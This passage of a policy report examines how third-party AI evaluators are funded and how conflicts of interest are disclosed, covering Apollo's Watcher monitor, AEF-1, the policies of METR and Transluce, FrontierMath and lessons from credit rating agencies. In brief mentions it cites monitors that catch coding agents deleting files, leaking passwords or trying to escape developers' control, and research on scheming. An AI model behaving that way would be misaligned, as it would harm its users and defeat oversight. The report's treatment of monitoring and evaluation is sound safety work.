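Apollo also thinks that the right product reduces risk directly. In *The case for AGI safety products*, its chief executive, Hobbhahn, defines these as products that are profitable and also meaningfully increase the safety of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Such a product should improve safety more than it improves models' capabilities, and there should be a clear reason to think it will still work on much stronger systems. A monitor for coding agents is a plausible candidate.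 It can catch an agent deleting files today, and a later version might catch one trying to escape its developers' control.

Hobbhahn also thinks that in some areas, AI systems are now advanced enough that researchers can learn at least as much from customer feedback as from traditional research. This is quite convincing for monitors, because customers' agents will misbehave in ways that researchers did not think of, and customers will complain about false alarms.

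Others in the field make a broader case for commercial funding. BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups* contrasts safety built into products that customers rely on with papers that governments or labs may ignore. Andon Labs concedes that the market for AI safety is very small now, but expects it to grow a lot and points out that venture capitalists exist to fund long-term bets. It also complains that the field has far more researchers and philosophers than entrepreneurs. On this view, the work often wouldn't get done without commercial funding, which is a fair challenge to anyone who would prefer evaluators to sell nothing.

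### The case against

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn argues that the case for such products depends on whether the incentives to reduce extreme risks are close enough to those that come from customers. If they aren't, he says, the products are an "actively bad idea", because customers' incentives pull the company towards less useful work.

Companies that use coding agents and safety researchers probably want similar things from evaluation for some problems and very different things for others. Both want to know when an agent leaks a password. But a company wants few false alarms and can tolerate missing something very rare, while a researcher worried about catastrophe might accept many false alarms to catch one rare event. The company also has no particular reason to pay for studying what a lab's unreleased models do inside the lab, which is where Apollo thinks some of the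 worst risks arise. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety*, an article in favour of commercial safety work, accepts that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to address the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems.

Apollo's research plans are partial evidence of whether its product is influencing its research. In *Apollo update May 2026* (2026), it announced that it was building a monitoring team alongside Watcher and would publish a lot of research on making monitors more accurate. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* describes Watcher as a way to bring that research into production. But the May plans also covered whether training against misaligned preferences will fail, better tests for scheming, and the governance of AI that automates AI research, none of which would obviously help sell software. Watcher was only three months old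 at the time, so the same comparison would be more informative in two years.

Venture capital makes the pressure stronger because a fund's successes have to make up for its failures. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of ten companies, expects nine to fail and wants to triple its money. The one success has to return $30 million, thirty times the fund's investment in it. The fund can't tell in advance which company will succeed, so it looks for that potential in all of them. A business that sells careful evaluations to five or six labs can rarely grow that much, but one that sells monitoring to every company with agents might. When researchers' time is short, investors will want it spent on the monitoring product.

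They also need a way to turn their shares into money, often by selling the company. OpenAI's reported interest in Goodfire suggests that a lab could be the buyer.

These objections are stronger against using product revenue to pay for evaluations than against selling safety products. Anyone deciding how far to trust an evaluator should ask whether its evaluation team has its own budget, and what would happen to that budget if the product had a bad year. There is more reason to trust an evaluator that funds its public reports with donations and its software with investment than one that pays for both from the same account. Apollo still uses some philanthropic money for research, which helps, although it hasn't published the share.

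### A common fund or a clearinghouse

If labs paid for evaluations without choosing the evaluator, evaluators' ownership ties would matter less. Several proposals try to arrange this, or to find someone other than the lab to pay.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Common fund | The fund's administrator | Labs, in proportion to their AI spending, with optional donations |
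| Clearinghouse | A federal body, from a list of accredited auditors | Labs that opt in, through a fee |
| Government testing | A public agency, which tests models itself or hires a contractor | Taxpayers |
| Insurance | The insurer, or the insured company from a list the insurer accepts | The insured company, through its premium |
| Certification | Usually the company that wants the certificate | That company, and its customers through higher prices |

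Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million. They note that this is similar to what large American companies pay their financial auditors, and that it would rise as the AI companies built more. A single $10 million contribution would cover the computing costs of about 25 investigations like the Hugging Face inquiry, but not the staff costs.

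An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, give them a protected way to report interference, and rotate those who had worked with one company for a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring in the founding members and provide the initial funding.

The fund's main weakness is that labs could leave it. A lab that disliked a report could stop contributing, or keep contributing but refuse to give that assessor access. If two or three labs supplied most of the money, the administrator might start choosing assessors those labs liked, which would move the conflict of interest from the evaluator to the fund. Long commitments would help, as would a seat for the public on the body that runs the fund. The Gujarat trial offers encouraging evidence for central payment, but it also included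 repeat measurements, and the proposed fund has no equivalent.

In September 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed putting a similar arrangement under government oversight. Congress would create a clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, collect a fee from labs that opted in, and act as a neutral intermediary in assigning auditors. The fee would also help new firms enter the market, which matters because letting labs choose their auditor does little for the public if only three exist.

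One reason the memo gives for having private auditors do the testing is that recent Supreme Court decisions are likely to erode the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body. A president who could pressure an agency to approve a favoured lab's model might also pressure the clearinghouse to assign that lab a lenient auditor. Assigning auditors by lottery and publishing the draw would make this harder to do quietly.

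An opt-in fee also lets the labs most in need of an audit decline. Congress, insurers or large customers would have to make participation worth more than it costs. Accreditation also requires agreement on what a competent audit looks like, and there is little so far. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. A clearinghouse that fixed its standards too early could accredit firms for being good at running outdated tests.

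Governments have started to set up accreditation for evaluators without changing who pays them. California's SB 813 requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. In Singapore, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* recognises companies that test generative AI applications and introduces them to potential customers. The introductions help new testers find work, but customers can still pick the tester they expect to be most lenient.

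The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which calls on AI companies to bring in outside assessors, leaves this open too. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) says the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts, and calls for minimum qualifications and disclosure of conflicts. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from such requirements, so it is worth looking for other support for her argument. The Federation of American Scientists, which has no such business, reached a similar conclusion.

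### Government testing

A government that tests models itself doesn't depend on a lab to renew its contract. Thurnherr and colleagues think public bodies are particularly well suited to testing for the most sensitive risks, such as whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because the testers may need classified information. Government testers can also keep their test questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme at the US standards institute that evaluates models on blind datasets, which labs cannot train on.

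When a public institute does the evaluations, taxpayers bear the whole cost, and the funding may not last. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that spending cuts could make the institute a single point of failure if nobody else were able to do the work, and they recommend that governments also fund outside evaluators. NTIA, an American telecommunications agency, reached much the same view in *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), after commenters told it that evaluators lacked staff, computing power and money and could become captured by the companies that hired them.

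A government that buys a lab's models or wants its national champions to win has its own conflicts of interest, and secrecy can also protect it from criticism. In September 2026 Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported that the campaign group Protect Democracy had sued over how little federal agencies had revealed about their testing of frontier models. The government soon released 132 pages of records, though Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stressed that the disclosure was partial. The allegations don't prove that anyone manipulated a test, but if outsiders can't see the methods, they can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because its maker had political connections.

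### Insurers and users

Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate evaluations, since they lose money if a customer is riskier than it looked. Steam boiler inspection is an encouraging precedent. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs formed an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into TÜV, whose organisations now inspect products from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer substantially lower premiums to AI companies that have credible outside evaluations.

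Boilers explode one at a time, but a flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers on the same day. An insurer might refuse to cover that risk or cap what it would pay, and would then have little reason to investigate it. Insurers also care only about harm that somebody can claim for. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want laws that clearly assign responsibility for damage caused by advanced AI. Without such laws, a careless lab might never pay a higher premium.

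Users already pay for some evaluation indirectly, through certificates that their suppliers buy. Desai points to a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. The retesting is valuable because agents change so often. But the supplier normally hires the assessor, so the assessor again has an incentive to please its customer, and small suppliers will go without certification if it is too expensive.

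Charging readers for reports would give evaluators a reason to please readers instead. Hospitals or banks could subscribe together and decide which models they wanted tested. But a report is most useful to the public when anyone can read it, and nobody has a reason to subscribe if reports are free. The subscribers could publish their findings after a few months, though by then they might have switched to newer models.

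None of these payers can make a lab give evaluators access. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access, and sometimes contracts, on evaluators' behalf. An evaluator would then have less reason to fear that one harsh report would end its access, and the government would learn what terms labs had been asking for. This would cost far less than building a clearinghouse, and a government could try it with a single lab.

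## Reading and comparing disclosure rules

Outsiders mostly depend on an evaluator to disclose its other interests, no matter who pays it. What it must disclose depends on the rules it has adopted, which vary a lot. Some cover a lab's spending on the evaluator's software, while others cover only grants, shares and jobs. The law requires credit rating agencies to make certain disclosures, but most of the rules for AI evaluators are voluntary, and evaluators wrote many of them.

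A rule can require an evaluator to disclose an interest, to keep the affected person out of the assessment (recusal), or to refuse the interest altogether. A strict ban on something minor can make a policy look tougher than it is, so it helps to test each policy on a specific case, such as a lab that buys the evaluator's monitoring software.

### AEF-1

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum conditions for calling an AI evaluation independent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites a first version, updated on 4 December 2025, whose first author is Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the forum's founding members. AEF-1 therefore comes partly from the organisations it is meant to constrain. This is common for industry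 standards and brings in people who know the work, but it is also a reason to look for gaps that favour those organisations.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1 as a check on whether a particular evaluation met minimum conditions. The evaluator needs at least open-ended access, meaning it can send the model any inputs it likes. It also needs enough time and computing power for exploratory tests, and control over the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results are presented.

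Three sections deal with conflicts of interest:

- Section 2.2 requires that the system provider, usually a lab, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- Section 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and implement a conflict of interest policy for its independent evaluations.
- Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", including any stake that a competitor of the lab holds in the evaluator.

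A checklist presents the conditions as questions, one of which is whether any of the evaluation's staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

Of these three sections, only 2.2 rules out a relationship with the lab, and it rules out only control, which is a demanding test. A lab that buys half of what an evaluator sells has a lot of influence over it, but may have no seat on its board and no say in its budget. Section 2.4 is more useful here because its general duty covers a large software contract, which is plainly a potential conflict, even if nobody thought of agent products when drafting the rule. But a general duty relies on the evaluator to recognise its own conflict, and busy staff are more likely to answer only the checklist's specific questions.

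SecureBio, which co-developed AEF-1, has published how it applies the standard. It charges some companies for the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others, and it discloses which in every public report. It never accepts funding that depends on the results. A developer can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to redact, but has no authority to remove an unfavourable finding.

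### The open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter goes further than AEF-1 on commercial ties. It asks labs to embed only evaluators that they do not own or govern and that have no "other significant commercial business with them". It also says these evaluators should not accept any reward that depends on their findings.

The condition on commercial business is the most relevant to agent products, but its wording is vague. "Other" presumably means anything apart from the evaluation. That definition is easy to apply to a licence for monitoring software but hard to apply to Goodfire, whose assessment of OpenAI consists largely of using its own platform on OpenAI's training runs.

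"Significant" has no defined threshold. A $300,000 licence is 2% of income for an evaluator that earns $15 million a year and 30% for one that earns $1 million, but a negligible expense for almost any lab. It is better to compare the payment with the evaluator's income than with the lab's budget, because the evaluator's judgement is at risk.

It is also unclear whether "them" means all frontier labs or just the one under assessment. If it means all of them, an evaluator that sold a lot of software to Google could not work inside OpenAI. That restriction has some merit, because a competitor's supplier may have reasons to judge OpenAI harshly. But it would also exclude many of the companies that know most about monitoring agents.

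Under either reading, outsiders often can't check whether the condition is met. Apollo has not named Watcher's customers, so readers of its reports on OpenAI can't tell whether OpenAI is one of them. Apollo could settle this in one sentence by saying whether any frontier lab buys Watcher.

### Transluce, METR and Apollo

Transluce's policy, last updated on 3 November 2026, is the clearest of the three on product sales. It allows Transluce to sell products and evaluations to labs, and it defines funding as donations or revenue, so income from Docent counts as funding. Each year, Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from labs and their employees. When it publishes findings about a system, it discloses whether it has received funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees.

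These two disclosures complement each other. If a lab bought Docent in January 2027 and Transluce assessed that lab in March, the annual figure might not appear for another year, but Transluce would have to mention the payment in its March report. It might not have to state the amount, though readers would want to know whether the lab had bought one team's licence or provided a fifth of Transluce's budget.

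Transluce will not take funding that gives a funder editorial control or puts a subject off limits. It bars anyone who works for a lab or has a significant financial interest in it from evaluating that lab's systems. Staff who carry out or oversee evaluations must report other potential conflicts, which Transluce may handle by recusing them or scrutinizing their work more closely. The policy sets no figure for "significant" and doesn't mention former jobs or job offers, so it relies heavily on staff to recognize what they should report.

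METR's conflict of interest policy, quoted by Bak-Coleman, uses a more general test. Staff are to write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on an assessment and what each person contributed. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all of it would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. METR promises to mitigate conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

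The test can cover a job from ten years ago, a sibling's shares or a close friendship without listing any of them. But METR itself decides what a reasonable outsider would think, and people who know and like a colleague find it hard to imagine a stranger's suspicion. An outside panel could apply the same test more convincingly. METR has less need for a rule on product sales because it has no product and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses free tokens from them.

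METR also tells readers when a lab has made it leave something out. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a summary of what Anthropic removed. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust.

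Apollo published four rules in Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), presenting them as some details of a longer internal policy:

1. It does not accept work if the pay depends on the outcome.
2. It does not accept miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
3. It recuses any individual who has a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation.
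4. It does not accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

None of these rules mentions product sales, which is understandable because Apollo published them on 26 November 2025, about two months before it announced that it was becoming a for-profit company and about three months before it launched Watcher. Read literally, the second rule would stop OpenAI from giving Apollo a $50,000 grant but not from buying $1 million of its monitoring software. The third rule has a similar gap, because an Apollo researcher who owns shares in Apollo would benefit if a lab became a large Watcher customer, even with no financial interest in the lab.

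The four rules also don't require any disclosure. Apollo may well have stricter internal rules, and publishing the full policy would take very little effort.

### European and local law

The EU has gone furthest towards official independence criteria for evaluators of general-purpose models. The AI Act requires developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice gives the details, including a role for outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, reports on a July workshop where the Commission's AI Office presented a proposal for what to require of those evaluators to experts from 19 organisations.

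The AI Office wants to score evaluators on both qualifications and independence, meaning freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A monitoring contract could plausibly count as financial influence, and a score can reflect the contract's size in a way that a yes-or-no question can't. But a very skilled evaluator could offset poor independence with a high score for qualifications, so independence needs its own minimum score.

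These are the office's current views, which it says may change, and they are not binding. They could still matter, because the office checks whether developers comply with the Act. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the developer would pay the fine, it would have a reason to ask evaluators awkward questions about their customers.

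Stricter criteria could also reduce outside evaluation. The code of practice excuses a lab from using an outside evaluator if it has searched early and failed to find a qualified, independent one. If the AI Office disqualified every evaluator that sells software to labs, some labs might end up with no outside evaluation.

Two laws already in force for other technologies set stricter terms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires annual audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. It bars an auditor that sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, and the auditor must promise not to sell any for 12 months after the audit. If a similar rule applied to Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI, and monitoring software counted as a related service, Apollo could not sell Watcher to OpenAI for 28 months. The Act also forbids fees that depend on the audit's result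 and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get a bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. An auditor isn't independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. It also isn't independent if, at any point during the audit, it is employed by the employer or the vendor or has a significant financial interest in either. The employment test covers only the period of the audit, so an auditor who left the vendor a week before the audit began could pass it.

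California's SB 813 may eventually produce independence rules for frontier AI as well.

### Which rules cover an agent product

The table leaves out the EU's scoring system because it is still a proposal. "General duty" means the rule has no specific term for the interest but requires disclosure of potential conflicts in general.

| Interest | AEF-1 | Open letter | Transluce | METR | Apollo's four rules |
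|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product sales to the assessed lab | General duty | No significant business besides the evaluation | Allowed and disclosed | Takes no money from AI companies | Not mentioned |
| Products that compete with the lab's | General duty | General duty | Staff report potential conflicts | Has no product | Not mentioned |
| Share of revenue from labs | General duty | "Significant" not defined | Published yearly | None, but uses free tokens | Not mentioned |
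| Equity in labs | Disclosed | General duty | Organisation holds none; staff with significant interests recused | Reasonable-person test | Staff with a financial interest recused |
| Investors | No control by the assessed lab; competitors' stakes disclosed | No ownership by labs | None, as a non-profit | None, as a non-profit | No investment from labs it evaluates |
| Past and future jobs | Checklist asks only about current jobs | General duty | Current lab staff recused; others report conflicts | Reasonable-person test | Not mentioned |
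| Family | Equity of spouses and dependants | General duty | Financial interests of spouses and dependants | Reasonable-person test | Not mentioned |
| Donors | General duty | Funding should survive harsh findings | Share from lab employees published | No donations from frontier lab employees | No miscellaneous grants from labs it evaluates |
| Look-back period | None in the employment question | None | None for jobs | No cut-off | None |
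| Publication | Evaluator controls its analysis | Time-limited redaction for a few listed reasons | No editorial control by funders | Discloses labs' redactions | No misrepresentation of results |
| Sanctions | None; adoption is voluntary | None | Recusal of individuals | Disclosure of unmitigated conflicts | Recusal of individuals |

Suppose a lab pays an evaluator $500,000 a year, a tenth of the evaluator's income, for monitoring software and then asks it to assess an unreleased model. Under AEF-1, the evaluator could do the assessment if it disclosed the contract. Under the open letter, the lab should probably choose another evaluator. Transluce could accept both the contract and the assessment but would have to disclose the funding. METR would have turned the money down. Apollo's published rules don't address this case.

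If the lab makes a rival monitor but buys nothing from the evaluator, only general duties apply. The evaluator would have to decide, without being asked, that its competing product was a conflict worth mentioning. This is a serious gap because Apollo has already been in that position with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Sanctions are the weakest part of every column. None of these documents describes a penalty for an evaluator that leaves out a contract, such as withdrawing the report or suspending the evaluator from the forum. The evaluator might lose its reputation if somebody found out.

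### Bak-Coleman's objection to the whole network

Joe Bak-Coleman published the most detailed public criticism of these rules in two posts. In the first, dated 28 November 2026, he mapped the ties between AI companies, charities and the forum's twelve members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and an oil-funded charity paid for the inspectors.

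The comparison works as a test of public perception but less well for choosing between evaluators, because it treats METR, which refuses money from labs and their employees, much like an evaluator that accepts money from both. A rule that disqualified anyone with a link to this network would also exclude most people who know how to test a frontier model. Asking evaluators to disclose their large donors' stakes in AI companies would have a much smaller downside, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 does not require this.

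One person on the map links an agent product to METR, an evaluator that has none. Rajiv Dattani is a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, and the open letter lists Dattani as a co-founder of AIUC, which certifies AI agents. AIUC's customers want evidence that their agents are safe, and many of those agents run on models that METR assesses. The link is remote, and nothing suggests that it has affected METR's work. But METR's test, as quoted, applies to staff working on an assessment, so it wouldn't automatically cover a board member.

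After the first post, people involved in the forum contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed to AEF-1 as their guidelines on independence. Bak-Coleman read all 19 pages and argued in a second post on 3 December that AEF-1 is full of loopholes and ignores existing research on conflicts of interest.

### Testing the criticisms of AEF-1

Bak-Coleman's best point is about employment. Because the checklist asks only whether staff "simultaneously" work for the lab or a competitor, someone who left last month, finished a consulting contract last week or has a job offer in hand can truthfully answer no. There are three examples:

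- One of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The entry for simultaneous employment was still "No".
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and is a listed contributor to the system card for GPT-4o, the document that described the model's safety testing. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o.
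- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't show the earlier job.

Bak-Coleman is right about the checklist but only partly right about AEF-1 as a whole, because section 2.4 requires disclosure of relevant potential conflicts whether or not the checklist covers them. A job negotiation with the company under assessment is a very clear example of such a conflict.

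The Anthropic example also counts partly in METR's favour. Bak-Coleman learned of the job talks from METR's own report, and METR disclosed them even though the checklist would have let it leave them out. Disclosure may not have been enough, though. METR could have moved someone hoping to join Anthropic to a different project for a few weeks, unless nobody else had the necessary skills.

The other two cases are weaker. Consulting on persuasion gave Hewitt no obvious stake in GPT-4o's mental health results, although a reader might reasonably want to know about Hewitt's work on the model's safety documentation. In the other case, the main question is whether Cunningham kept any OpenAI shares after the job ended. A one-line disclosure in each report would have answered these questions.

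Medical and scientific journals handle this with a look-back period. Bak-Coleman cites *PNAS*, which counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. The disclosure form of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors uses 36 months for most relationships. A researcher who left a lab in January 2023 and evaluated it in December 2026 would have to disclose the job under the 48-month rule but not the 36-month one.

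AEF-1 could fix most of this with a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation has worked or consulted for the lab or a competitor, or discussed a job with either, in the last 48 months. This would produce many more disclosures, most of them harmless, because so many people in the field have worked at a lab.

Bak-Coleman's second objection is that section 2.2 bars the assessed lab from controlling the evaluator but doesn't bar the lab's competitors from doing so. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and vice versa. That is a fair reading of the section, and the forum could close the gap by adding "or its direct competitors", which the checklist already uses for employment.

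The example is Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in before OpenAI brought it in as an assessor. Bak-Coleman adds that section 2.4 of AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 therefore handles this case through disclosure. Disqualifying an assessor over an investment like this would require a stricter rule than a ban on control.

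Bak-Coleman points to a stricter rule from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write joint guidelines for doctors. They count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one in the guideline. A member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. AI evaluators could easily adapt this rule. A company that sells a monitor could help find weaknesses in a lab's own monitor, and someone without a rival product could write the overall conclusion.

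The third objection concerns family and friends. AEF-1 addresses direct equity held by a spouse or dependant, so it does not cover the sister in Bak-Coleman's invented story, who owns the lab and offers her brother a job. The general duty in section 2.4 would again cover her if the evaluator were honest. Any list of relatives will leave someone out, and nobody can be expected to know a cousin's investments. METR's reasonable-person test works better than a longer list would, because it depends on what the evaluator knows and how close the relationship is.

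Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the prospect of future access, which may be the hardest problem. AEF-1 examines one evaluation at a time, but Adan and colleagues argue that independence also depends on whether an evaluator can keep working across model releases without risking its access. In their study of 12 African evaluation projects, those that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing, funding or model access had at most partial independence. They counted a provider's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider could withdraw them. A disclosure form can't prevent a provider from withdrawing support, but a contract that guarantees access for several releases could.

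The forum and its members had little time to answer the second post before 5 December. Their strongest reply would probably be that section 2.4 already covers most of these cases, but that would be more convincing if the checklist included questions about them.

### What late disclosure cost FrontierMath

The best-known disclosure failure in AI evaluation involved FrontierMath, a benchmark whose quality few people questioned. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 as a set of original, extremely difficult mathematics problems written by dozens of mathematicians. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%. Epoch added a note to its paper saying that OpenAI had supported the project only after that announcement.

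OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the funding until around the time of the o3 announcement. Some mathematicians who wrote problems said they had not known that OpenAI had access. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and later a founder of Mechanize, admitted in January 2025 that Epoch should have pushed harder for permission to be open. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems to check the results.

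There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But because the funding was disclosed late, many people first learned of it just after o3 got a remarkably high score, when the worst interpretation was the easiest to believe. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The lower score had innocent explanations. The public version differed from the one OpenAI tested in December, and OpenAI's test had used a different selection of problems and probably more computing power. Readers who already distrusted the first score had little reason to accept these explanations.

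If Epoch had disclosed the funding in November, the mathematicians could have considered it when deciding whether to take part, and readers could have waited for an independent result. Disclosure would have done OpenAI little harm. Epoch now publishes its funders and grants, which is a clear improvement.

The case also shows why a disclosure rule has to cover the funding contract as well as the report. An evaluator that has agreed to keep its funding secret can't fulfill a promise to disclose it. Section 2.4 of AEF-1 and Transluce's policy would both have required disclosure with the first results. Apollo's four rules would have required it only if the funding had broken one of their bans.

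### How disclosure affects advisers and readers

Disclosure can also make biased advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in several jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each person got advice from someone who had examined the jars up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Some of those paid for high estimates knew that the estimator would be told about the incentive.

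Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden incentive to aim high suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed incentive about $24. Estimators discounted the advice more when they knew about the incentive, but their discount grew by less than $3 while the advice rose by about $4, so their final estimates were higher than when they had not known about it. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that they felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

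The advisers in the coin-guessing study were strangers with no reputation to protect, and nobody could check their work. An AI evaluator that exaggerates may have to report to the same readers again, and others can repeat some of its tests. The effect should therefore be weakest for benchmark scores and strongest for overall judgements of risk, which few outsiders can check.

Later experiments were more encouraging. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When advisers knew they would have to disclose a conflict, most avoided it so that they could report having none. This suggests that evaluators should know the disclosure rule before they negotiate a product contract, when they can still turn the contract down, rather than only when they write the report.

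Readers don't always make good use of disclosures either. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) gave doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted a trial less if a company had funded it, whether the trial was rigorous or sloppy. If readers of AI evaluations do the same, an evaluator that discloses a lab contract will lose credibility however good its methods are, while one that hides a contract will keep its credibility until somebody finds out.

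Sometimes disclosures have no measurable effect. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019), John, Loewenstein and colleagues ran a trial at a medical journal with about 1,500 submitted papers. Reviewers who saw the authors' disclosures rated the papers' quality about the same as reviewers who didn't. This may be partly because a bare list of companies doesn't tell a reviewer what to do differently.

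A useful disclosure from an AI evaluator is specific enough to act on. Readers learn almost nothing from "We have commercial relationships with AI developers." They would learn far more from a statement that the assessed lab bought monitoring software worth 8% of the evaluator's income last year, that the contract is up for renewal in March, and that the person who wrote the conclusions has no part in sales. They could then look more closely at any finding that might affect the renewal, and trust the rest of the report about as much as before.

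## Applying the safeguards used for credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade borrowers and their bonds by how likely repayment is, from AAA at the top down to default. Like many AI evaluators, they are private companies that judge organisations that may also be their customers. US and European law requires them to disclose their conflicts of interest and, largely because of the 2008 financial crisis, bans some conflicts outright.

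### How issuers came to pay

John Moody began publishing grades for railroad bonds in 1909, and for about sixty years rating agencies made their money by selling ratings to investors. The spread of photocopiers made this harder, because one subscriber could copy the ratings for others. Issuers, the companies and governments that sell bonds, also had more reason to pay for ratings after the railroad Penn Central defaulted in 1970 and investors became nervous about unrated debt. Moody's began charging issuers that year, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

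Moody's began charging bond issuers four years before S&P did, which made it possible to test whether ratings depend on who pays. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors. Once S&P charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was limited to bonds on which S&P could expect a larger fee or whose credit quality was low, so a general change in S&P's methods probably doesn't explain it.

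The study compares the agencies with each other, so it can't show which of them was right before 1974. S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid, because investors have preferences of their own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants' ratings leaned towards the paying investor's position, though less when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice the bias. An AI evaluator whose customers are hospitals or banks could face similar pressure, since a bank that has already installed a model would not want the evaluator to find it dangerous.

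### Inflated ratings before 2008

A mortgage-backed security gives investors a claim on the payments from thousands of home loans. The bank that assembles it can rearrange the loans and the order in which investors get paid until most of the security qualifies for an AAA rating. Before 2008, rating agencies helped banks do this by explaining their models and selling assessments of what rating a hypothetical deal would get. Banks could also show a deal to several agencies and hire the most generous one, a practice called ratings shopping. A few banks brought a large share of the deals, so an agency that annoyed one of them could lose a lot of business.

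The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 eventually lost that rating. According to Carrier Management (2013), the commission blamed the rating agencies for helping to start the worst recession since the Great Depression. Former Moody's employees testified that after the company went public, it encouraged staff to focus on revenue and market share. An AI evaluator that has just taken venture capital could face similar commercial pressure.

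The best evidence on rating agencies that sell other services comes from India, where researchers could see what companies paid for those services. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* found that agencies gave companies that bought these services from them higher ratings than other agencies did. These companies also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, and both effects grew with the amount paid. The defaults suggest that the ratings were too high, which makes this evidence clearer than the mixed evidence on auditors who sold consulting. The Indian case is also the closest parallel to an evaluator that sells monitoring software to a lab it assesses.

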